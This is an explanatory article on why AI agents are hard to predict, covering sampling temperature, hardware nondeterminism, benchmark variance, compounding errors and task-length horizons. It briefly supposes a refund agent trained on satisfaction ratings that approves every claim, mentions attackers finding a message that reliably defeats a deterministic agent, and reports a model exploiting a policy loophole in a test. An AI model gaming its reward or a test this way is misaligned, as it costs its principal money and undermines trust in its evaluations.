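# Why AI agents are hard to predict: chance, emergence and open environments

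## What it means to predict an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching files, editing code, answering customers or moving money. Companies use agents for software development, research and customer service, and in much of this work nobody checks each step before it happens. People who hand work to an agent therefore have good reason to want to predict what it will do. How well they can do so depends on how agents work and on what exactly they are trying to predict.

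### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After "The parcel arrived", a model might put 20% on "late", 15% on "damaged" and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens (the figures are made up). The software that runs the model picks one token from this distribution, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this step several hundred times to write a page.

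The probabilities come from training. Developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, have the model predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch of predictions to make the right tokens more likely. Further training rewards responses that people or automatic checks rate highly, which makes the model follow instructions. Programmers never write down what the model should do in a particular case. As *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, just to generate text, and the model developed abilities that its makers had neither predicted nor intended.

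A model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers run it in a loop. When the model's output has a certain form, ordinary software treats it as a request to use a tool, such as a database search, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This software, called the scaffold or, by many engineers, the harness, runs the loop, offers the tools and keeps the record. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) separates it from the environment, the world in which the task takes place. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, counts the tools as a further part and stresses that an agent's behaviour depends on all of these together. A prediction about a model is therefore not yet a prediction about an agent, since the same model becomes a different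 agent when it has access to a bank account instead of read-only access to a calendar.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's outputs and the environment's responses. The outcome is distinct from both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The trajectory may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

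### A refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle one million refund requests a year, or about 2,700 a day. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds. The shop has instructed it to refund goods that arrive damaged or not at all, if the customer writes within 30 days, and to pass doubtful cases to the staff. This is an ordinary job for an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* named customer support, including looking up orders and issuing refunds, as one of two especially promising uses for agents.

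A customer writes that a kettle came with a cracked lid. The scaffold gives the model the shop's instructions, a description of the tools and the email. The model's first output is a request to look up the order. The scaffold runs the search and returns a record of one $40 kettle, delivered nine days ago. The model's next output is a request to refund the $40, which the payment system confirms. Its last output is a short reply, which the scaffold sends to the customer. This whole sequence is the trajectory, and it is a simple one. In another run, the customer might have given the wrong order number or attached a photograph of a different kettle.

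The principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that wants to foresee and control what the agent does. In this example, the principal is the shop. The customer wants a refund, though not necessarily the right one, and the developer who trained the model probably never hears about the kettle. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the word more broadly, to cover Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and end users. By that definition, a customer chatting with the shop's agent could also be a principal, and the customer and the shop would sometimes want opposite things.

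### How this differs from ordinary software

Instead of using a model, the shop could have put a form on its website with a menu of reasons for a refund. A programmer would have written a rule that refunds the price of the item if the reason is "damaged" and the delivery date lies within the last 30 days, and otherwise sends the form to the staff. Anyone who reads code could then say what will happen to any form. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same contrast with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a human specifically programmed it to. The refund agent has no such rule for a customer who writes that the kettle is fine, the box was soaked, it was meant as a present, and half the money back would do. The model will still produce some response. The numbers set in training determine how likely each response is, but nobody can work out the response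 by reading those numbers, as they could by reading the programmer's code.

Ordinary programs often surprise their programmers too, and by Rice's theorem, which *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Some systems also fall between a form and an agent. Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance and the model only fills in the steps. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are predictable and consistent, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can say beforehand how many steps the work will take. People therefore tend to use agents when they can foresee the least, as when a shop can't list every kind of refund request in advance.

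### Four things one might predict

"Can anyone predict what the agent will do?" runs together several questions, which can have different answers for the same agent:

- The next action: now that the email about the kettle has arrived, will the agent look up the order, write back for a photograph, or pay at once?
- The final outcome of a run: when it is over, has the shop paid the right amount to the right person?
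- The rate of a behaviour over many runs: in how many of the year's million cases will the agent pay a refund that the shop's policy forbids?
- The worst case: what is the most harmful thing the agent will do in any of them?

Different people need different predictions about an agent. The customer with the kettle cares about the outcome of one case, while the shop's accountant cares about the error rate. Suppose the accountant knows that 2% of a million cases will end in a wrongful refund, averaging about $40. That is 20,000 refunds totaling about $800,000, which a large shop can budget for. An insurer would first ask whether any single refund could reach $40,000, which the average doesn't show. How much foresight is enough also depends on how the agent is used. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) raises that question for AI weapons, where the worst case is more serious than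 a wrongful refund.

Researchers disagree partly because they are trying to predict different things. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict, precisely and consistently, the specific actions of an intelligent system, even for someone who knows its goals. By that standard, anything cleverer than its observer is unpredictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, focuses on predicting validity, meaning whether the result will be correct, safe or otherwise acceptable. It treats anticipating every step as impractical and perhaps not even desirable, since people use AI partly to get results they could not have produced themselves. The two positions are compatible, because people can sometimes predict whether an agent's result will be acceptable without predicting its specific actions.

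Chess shows that some of these targets can be predicted even when others cannot. A novice playing a strong chess engine cannot say where it will move next. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains why, using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov: anyone who could predict its exact moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Yet the novice knows who will win and roughly what a hundred games would look like. The novice can also bound the worst case, because however surprising the engine's moves are, it will not, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* puts it, reach out and upset the board. The novice can be sure of this because the engine's outputs are connected only to a display. The refund agent's outputs are connected to a payment system and to strangers' inboxes, so its worst case is much harder to bound, even if it is much less impressive than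 the engine.

A forecast of the next action can also leave out information that a forecast of the outcome contains. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player guessing the next move can only choose the best move he can find, so he makes the same guess whether Kasparov or Mr. G is to play. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only the probability he gives to a Kasparov win.

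The outcome can also be harder to predict than the first steps toward it. When two equally strong engines play each other, the first few moves will probably come from a well-known opening, but the result is uncertain. The refund agent is more like this than like the engine that easily beats a novice. Its first action will almost always be to look up the order, but whether the refund turns out to be right may depend on whether the customer cracked the lid, which the agent can't determine from emails, however well it reads them.

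### Random, unreliable, misaligned

People often use "unpredictable" loosely for three other properties, and an agent can have any of them without the rest.

No one can predict the next toss of a fair coin better than chance, but the proportion of heads over many tosses is predictable. In a million tosses, the number of heads will fall between 499,000 and 501,000 about 95% of the time. If the refund agent's mistakes were also independent and occurred at a known rate, the shop could forecast the yearly total closely without being able to predict which cases the agent would get wrong.

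In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader used the coin as an objection. Each toss is unpredictable but the total is predictable, so what is special about an unpredictable player who predictably wins? A thought experiment from Arbital answers this. On every turn of a game against Deep Blue, an observer writes down a probability for each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by drawing from those same probabilities. The observer's forecast for each move is the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something the observer missed, while an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The coin's total can be predicted from the probabilities of the single tosses alone, but predicting Deep Blue's win also requires knowing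 that the program selects moves that lead to a win. Real agents resemble both players. When the refund agent unexpectedly looks up a second order, it may be following a real clue in the email, or the software may have drawn an unlikely token, and the action alone does not show which.

Unpredictability does not require chance, either. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* it is relative to whoever is doing the predicting. Slightly simplified, the definition is

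$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[ S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid H),\, v\big) \right]$$

Here $V$ is the validity of the result (say, 1 if the refund is right and 0 if it is wrong), $H$ is what has happened so far, including the current case, and $v$ is the result that then occurs. $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of forecasting methods available on a budget $b$ of data and computing, and $S$ is a penalty for bad forecasts, such as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the actual 1 or 0. $\mathbb{Q}$ is the average penalty that remains with the best available method. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is always 0.7, and the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which no extra computing will lower. For a process that involves no chance, a perfect forecasting method exists in principle and $\mathbb{Q}$ could fall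 to zero, but finding that method may be hopeless in practice. For example, a language model that always took the most likely token would not be random, but the shop would still have no practical way to know its reply to an odd email without running it.

Unreliability is how often a system fails, and a system that fails often can still be predictable if its failures follow a known pattern. The same paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, another does worse as the fog thickens, and two fail with no evident relation to either. A passenger can use the first one safely by keeping it off mountain roads. Likewise, if a refund agent mishandles every order paid for by gift card, the shop can process those orders another way. An agent that makes the same number of mistakes with no evident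 pattern is worse, because the shop can't tell which orders it will mishandle.

Very high reliability limits this kind of unpredictability. If an agent is right in 99% of cases, a forecaster can put the probability of success at 0.99 every time and incur an average penalty of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, about 4% of the penalty for predicting a coin toss. But because this is an average, it doesn't show which cases will fail or how badly. In a million refund cases, the agent would still make about 10,000 errors, and the forecaster could not identify them beforehand or say how bad the worst would be.

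A misaligned agent, one that pursues something other than what its principal wants, can still be perfectly predictable. If the developers had trained the refund agent on customers' satisfaction ratings and it had learned to approve every claim, honest or not, its behaviour would be easy to forecast but ruinous. Under the formula above, a system that always produces the worst possible result has an unpredictability of zero, so the paper argues that predictability should be weighed together with validity and never pursued alone.

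An agent can also behave unpredictably without being clearly misaligned. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a simulated flight-booking test, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written because the designers had not foreseen its solution, but in Anthropic's judgment it served the customer better. Whether that counts as misaligned depends on who the principal is, and an airline might well see it differently. Developers deliberately accept some unpredictability. *Claude's Constitution* says that clear rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, and that good judgment copes better with situations the rules did not anticipate, "at some expense of predictability". Anthropic generally favours judgment and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where a mistake would have very serious consequences.

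## Randomness: why the same agent acts differently on the same task

Suppose the shop copies its order database into a test system and sends its agent the email about the cracked kettle lid twice. The model, instructions, tools and customer's words are the same both times, but the agent may look up the order in one run and write back for a photograph in the other. This can happen because the software that runs the model usually draws each token at random, according to probabilities the model computes. Even when it doesn't, the arithmetic behind those probabilities can give slightly different results between runs.

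### How a model picks an action

At each step a language model computes a score for every token it knows, which can be any number, positive or negative. The software then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the values add up to 1. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the top token gets nearly all the probability, while a high temperature narrows them and makes the other tokens more likely.

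Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through this formula for a customer-support agent, and the same exercise suits the refund agent. Suppose its model has read the kettle email and gives a score of 4 to looking up the order, 2 to asking for a photograph and 1 to paying at once, and nothing else has a real chance. (The scores are made up. Real actions also take several tokens to write, but the choice between two of them happens at the first token where they differ.)

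| Action | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 4 | 84.4% | 98.0% |
| Ask for a photograph | 2 | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Pay at once | 1 | 4.2% | 0.2% |

At temperature 1, the probability of paying at once is $e^1/(e^4 + e^2 + e^1) = 2.7/64.7$. If all the shop's 2,700 daily requests were like this one, the agent would pay without checking about 113 times a day at temperature 1 and about seven times at temperature 0.5. The model ranks the three actions in the same order at both temperatures.

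Developers can also use a setting called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold and drops the rest. At temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.95, the agent would never pay immediately at this step, because looking up the order and asking for a photograph together account for 95.8% of the probability. It could still pay too early at a later step.

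To make the draw, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and generates a number in that range. The agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.844, asks for a photograph if it is between 0.844 and 0.958, and pays if it is higher. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, which yields the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so sampling is repeatable in principle. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, and gives both the same seed. On an ordinary processor with matching software, the two copies should produce the same text token for token.

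Sampling an unlikely token often changes only the wording of a chat reply, but it can change an agent's action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different lists of people, and the agent bases everything it does afterwards on the list it gets.

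### Why temperature zero does not make runs repeat

If the temperature is set to zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score. Without a random draw, the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee that it will give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending a large open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They first differed at his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York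 City".

The cause is how computers add. They store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the remaining 3.4. The order of the additions affects how much is lost. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. The lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals. A language model computes each score from an enormous number of such sums.

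The reason the order changes between two identical requests is less obvious. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues give the usual explanation, that graphics chips do many calculations in parallel and these finish in an arbitrary order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It ran the same matrix multiplication on a graphics chip 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. It also argues that the routines models normally use to produce text avoid the kind of addition that depends on which calculation finishes first.

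According to the lab, the order of the additions depends mainly on how busy the server is. The server processes requests from many users in batches because this uses the chip more efficiently. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can do a whole sum for one request. When the batch is small, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The refund agent's model may compute slightly different scores for the same email at three in the afternoon and at three in the morning because a different number of people are using the server.

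The lab then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, at least for this model and serving software.

The rounding differences are tiny, and they change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a small Qwen model make 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text on its own and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In each case, the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other, which at temperature 1 is a split of about 51% to 49% between them. When they ran each text on its own a second time, no top token changed. But an answer consists of many choices, and if these changes occurred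 independently at that rate, an answer of about 365 tokens would have an even chance of containing at least one.

More precise arithmetic helps. In a comparison of number formats, a small model had 320 flips in bfloat16, a compact 16-bit format common in deployed models, and none in a 32-bit format, which needs about twice the memory and computing. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), higher precision reduces the variation but does not guarantee that it disappears. A developer can also miss the problem by happening to test only settings where it doesn't appear. For one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no differences with texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried, but with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores slightly at more than half of the steps.

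Rounding also affects agents that sample. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities over repeated runs of four models on chips from NVIDIA and Huawei. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, and the pattern was much the same for every model and chip. Hardware noise therefore has the most effect where no single token is nearly certain. Fu and colleagues suggest that a developer might use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how much reruns would vary.

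Temperature zero is no longer an option for users of some current models. OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model ignores the temperature setting, and it lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this variation matters for agents at work. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem and edits the code, and automatic tests check the result. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training on coding) and Mistral's Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and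 the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and a higher one that suited the model. They ran each of the twelve set-ups ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

Most researchers run an agent through a benchmark once and publish the score. In these experiments, the gap between the best and worst of ten passes by the same set-up ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst pass at temperature 0.6 and 26.4% in its best. If a new agent beats an old one by two or three points, the difference may therefore be due to chance. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer would need about nine passes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of two points, and about 36 passes for an improvement of one point.

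Bjarnason and colleagues rightly present this as bad news for benchmarks. But for a principal who wants to forecast a rate, a total that typically moves by a point or two is fairly predictable. The outcome of any one task varies far more.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread between passes in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. In some pairings the spread increased. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, for example, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may mean little, but the results show no sign of the drop to zero expected from a deterministic system.

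Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs on the same task to find the first token at which they differed. This token typically came within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, its median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero, so taking the most likely token delayed the divergence but did not prevent it.

In one task, such a split led one run to fail and another to succeed. The task was to make a small addition to the code that divides long lists into pages in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first run continued with "Let me search for" the relevant code and the second with "Let me check" Django's source. The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second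 searched the whole directory. The first run found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second run read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

This case shows that two runs with identical settings and nearly a hundred identical tokens can end in opposite results. It doesn't establish that the word "search" caused the first run to fail, because the agent made thousands of further choices in each run, some of them probably near-ties as well. To test that, one would have to restart the agent many times from each side of the split and compare the success rates.

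### Separating luck from difficulty

Running in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. An agent could get that average by solving the same third of the tasks every time or by having a one-in-three chance on each task. A principal would want to know which is true, because the agent's successes are predictable only in the first case.

Two measures help to tell them apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each run at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, they are

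$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Since nobody knows $p$ for each task, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both measures by counting. For a task with $s$ successes in $n$ runs, their estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

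where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$. They then average these values over all the tasks. Take a task that the agent solved in five of ten runs. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, of which one contains only successes and one only failures. The estimates for this task are therefore 251/252 for pass@5 and 1/252 for pass^5.

The table sets the results for two of the agents beside what they would be if every task were equally difficult.

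| | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 in nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| One run (pass@1) | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| At least one of five (pass@5) | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| All five (pass^5) | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Pass@5 if all tasks were equally difficult | 87.9% | 99.4% |
| Pass^5 if all tasks were equally difficult | 0.5% | 10.3% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would solve only $0.344^5$, or about 0.5%, of them in all five attempts. The actual figure is about thirty times higher. The number of tasks it solved at least once was also far lower than it would be if all tasks were equally hard. So its successes are concentrated in some tasks, and it almost never solves many others.

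The three measured figures also show how much luck remains. In an average set of five runs, DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time, and had mixed results on the other 37.4%. The mixed tasks account for the remaining 18.9 points of its 34.4% average, so it solved them in about half of its attempts. An observer could therefore do little better than a coin toss when predicting another attempt at a mixed task, but could predict the rest with confidence. Devstral-2 had fewer mixed tasks, at 27.1%, but its success rate on them was also close to one half.

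All this assumes that someone has already watched the agent attempt the same task several times. A principal can't use it to predict which group a new task will fall into.

Which measure matters depends on the job. A software team with good automatic tests can let an agent try five times and keep whichever version passes, so pass@5 fairly describes its results. The shop can't try several refunds on the same customer and keep the best one. If five customers send in the same complaint, it wants all five to get the right answer, so pass^5 is the relevant measure.

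### Would deterministic agents be predictable?

Batch-invariant routines can make 1,000 runs identical, so repeatability, at least, has a technical solution. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short texts with a smaller model in 26 seconds using ordinary software, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after improving one routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, built on the lab's method. Another system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then checks it and redoes the parts that fail, but only for requests that need an exact repeat. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reasonably concludes from this work that exact repeatability is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

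But a deterministic agent gives the same output only for the same input, and the shop hardly ever receives the same input twice. The next customer with a damaged kettle writes that "the top was split when I opened the box". The model computes new scores for this new text, and the batch-invariant routines don't ensure that the agent will treat the two customers alike. How much rewording changes the behaviour of real agents has to be measured. The agent's input also includes what its tools return, such as today's date or an order's current status.

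Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, show how sensitive a model can be even when chance plays no part. They took a small reasoning model, always chose the most likely token, and made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. In about 90% of the pairs of runs they compared, the texts were identical at first and only the model's internal numbers differed. Then this difference changed a single token, and the runs quickly diverged. When they limited the model to a moderately sized window of recent text, the altered prompt eventually fell outside that window and the runs never diverged.

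They interpret this as chaos, the exponential growth of tiny differences that makes weather hard to forecast. The label fits loosely, because the runs separated in jumps that exponential curves described poorly. The experiment on diverging texts also covered only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial agents. Whether or not this was chaos, knowing the model's input almost exactly was not enough to predict what it would write.

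Even on a deterministic server, an agent's score depends partly on luck. The agent makes the same choice at a given near-tie every time, but that choice depends on how a particular chip and software version happen to round. On the Django task, such a server would have produced the same run every time. That could have been the failed run, the successful one or some third run, and a software update might have switched it from one to another.

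If an agent were deterministic, the shop could predict how it would handle an email by first running it on that email in a copy of the shop's systems. The agent would then do exactly the same on the live systems, as long as they returned what the copies returned. This forecast would take as much computation as the run itself, and it wouldn't be reliable for an ordinary agent, which can act differently on a second run even when the systems return the same results.

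Repeatability is more useful after something has gone wrong. If the agent refunds $4,000 for a $40 kettle, an engineer can replay the run, change one line of the instructions and see whether the error goes away. If the agent varies between runs, the error might disappear by chance, and the engineer would wrongly credit the new instructions. To make replay possible, Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording everything the model received, every result its tools returned and the settings for choosing tokens. Even *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which opposes determinism as a general goal, describes exact repeatability as extremely valuable for debugging, for checking that an update has broken nothing, and for some scientific audits.

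However, always choosing the most likely token can lower an agent's success rate. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the coding tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero in nano-agent, and 34.4% against 19.2% in R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the exploration that sampling allows. Models that always choose the most likely token are also prone to repeat themselves, which may have contributed to the lower scores, though the experiment did not test for this. Temperature made no real difference for two other models in nano-agent. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, and Qwen3-32B averaged 16.4% at both temperatures tested. Sampling also makes it worthwhile to try again, because a fully deterministic agent repeats the same attempt whenever the task is unchanged. Its pass@5 and pass^5 therefore both equal its pass@1.

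Joshi and colleagues also raise a safety objection. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a tester who sees only one fixed answer per prompt may never see the rare dangerous ones. Once an attacker finds a message that defeats a deterministic agent, the same message will work every time. These are good reasons to test an agent with many samples, but they count more against always taking the most likely token than against repeatability. If the server uses batch-invariant routines and the scaffold records the seed of every run, the agent can still act differently from one run to the next, and an engineer can replay any run exactly. A company that runs its own model could set this up, but one that rents a hosted model depends on the provider. Hydari and Iqbal point out that even providers that let customers set a seed may promise only their best effort at repeatable results,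 because the systems behind the service can change.

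## Long tasks: how errors accumulate and whether they follow a pattern

The refund agent settles most cases in three or four steps. Suppose the shop now asks it to compare last month's refunds with the bank statements, trace every mismatch and correct the accounts. That might take a hundred steps, and a mistake at any of them could leave the accounts wrong. Two runs of the same agent usually diverge almost at once, so a job this long gives them many chances to produce different results. How often the agent gets the accounts right depends on how often it makes a mistake and what happens afterward.

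### A hundred steps at 99%

If a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the job succeeds only when every step does, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$ this is 0.366, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right would finish the accounts correctly in about 37% of its runs. At 99.9% per step, it would do so in about 90%. The chance of success falls to one half after $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

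Agents sometimes recover from mistakes, and one step's outcome can affect the next, but the formula assumes that neither happens.

Agents can correct some of their own mistakes. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again, and the accounts agent can go back when its totals don't match. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models learned to backtrack and correct errors when developers trained them with more room to reason. Even a moderate ability to do this can greatly raise an agent's success rate. If the accounts agent catches and repairs nine of every ten slips, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its success rate rises from 37% to 90%. But some slips can't be repaired, such as a payment that has already left the bank.

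Sinha and colleagues found that language models became more likely to err on a long task when the text they were working from already contained their own errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. The models were given the plan and the knowledge the task required, so they only had to carry it out. Limits on handling long texts did not fully explain the effect. Larger size alone did not eliminate it, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced it. A plausible cause is that language models learn to continue text in the way it began, so they tend to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

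Self-conditioning does not change $p^n$, because in that model a single error makes the whole job fail. It matters for agents that can recover, since an error the agent has not yet fixed makes another more likely. It also makes errors cluster. The accounts agent might misread the date format on one statement and then wrongly change forty entries to match, while making no errors in the other eleven months.

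### The half-life of an agent

Nobody can say exactly how many steps a real task contains, so researchers instead measure its length by the time a person would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the usual measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's success rate at each length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People often misread the figure as how long an agent can work alone.

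The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Suppose that for every minute of human work a task contains, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake, however far it has already come. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. A constant hazard makes success decay exponentially with length, as a radioactive sample does with time:

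$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. This is the formula $p^n$ again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord also reasoned in much the same way, that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more of them.

If the hazard is constant, the measured 50% horizon $h$ determines the horizon at every other level of reliability. An agent succeeds with probability $q$ on tasks of length $h \log_2(1/q)$, which is 32% of $h$ for 80% success and 1.45% of $h$ for 99%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. With a constant hazard, a model with a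 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 8.7 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes.

### Checking the half-life against measurements

METR has published 80% horizons for earlier models, and they are shorter than a constant hazard predicts. It put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, so a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured figure was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), who relays METR's results in *tdko's Shortform*. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates in February 2026 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, where a constant hazard would give 4 hours 40 minutes. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting the next month, so the comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 is less certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that better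 modelling might lengthen the 80% horizons by about 20%, and can't rule out 50%. Even a 50% increase would raise GPT-5's 80% horizon only to about 38 minutes, which is still below the 44 minutes a constant hazard predicts.

The curve that METR fits has a second adjustable number, $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

A model's 50% and 80% horizons together determine $\beta$, and the curve then gives a horizon for any other success rate. The table shows what a 27-hour model's horizons would be with a constant hazard, and with a curve of the same shape as those of the two earlier models.

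| Success rate | Constant hazard | Shape of GPT-5's curve | Shape of Claude Opus 4.6's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.0 hours |
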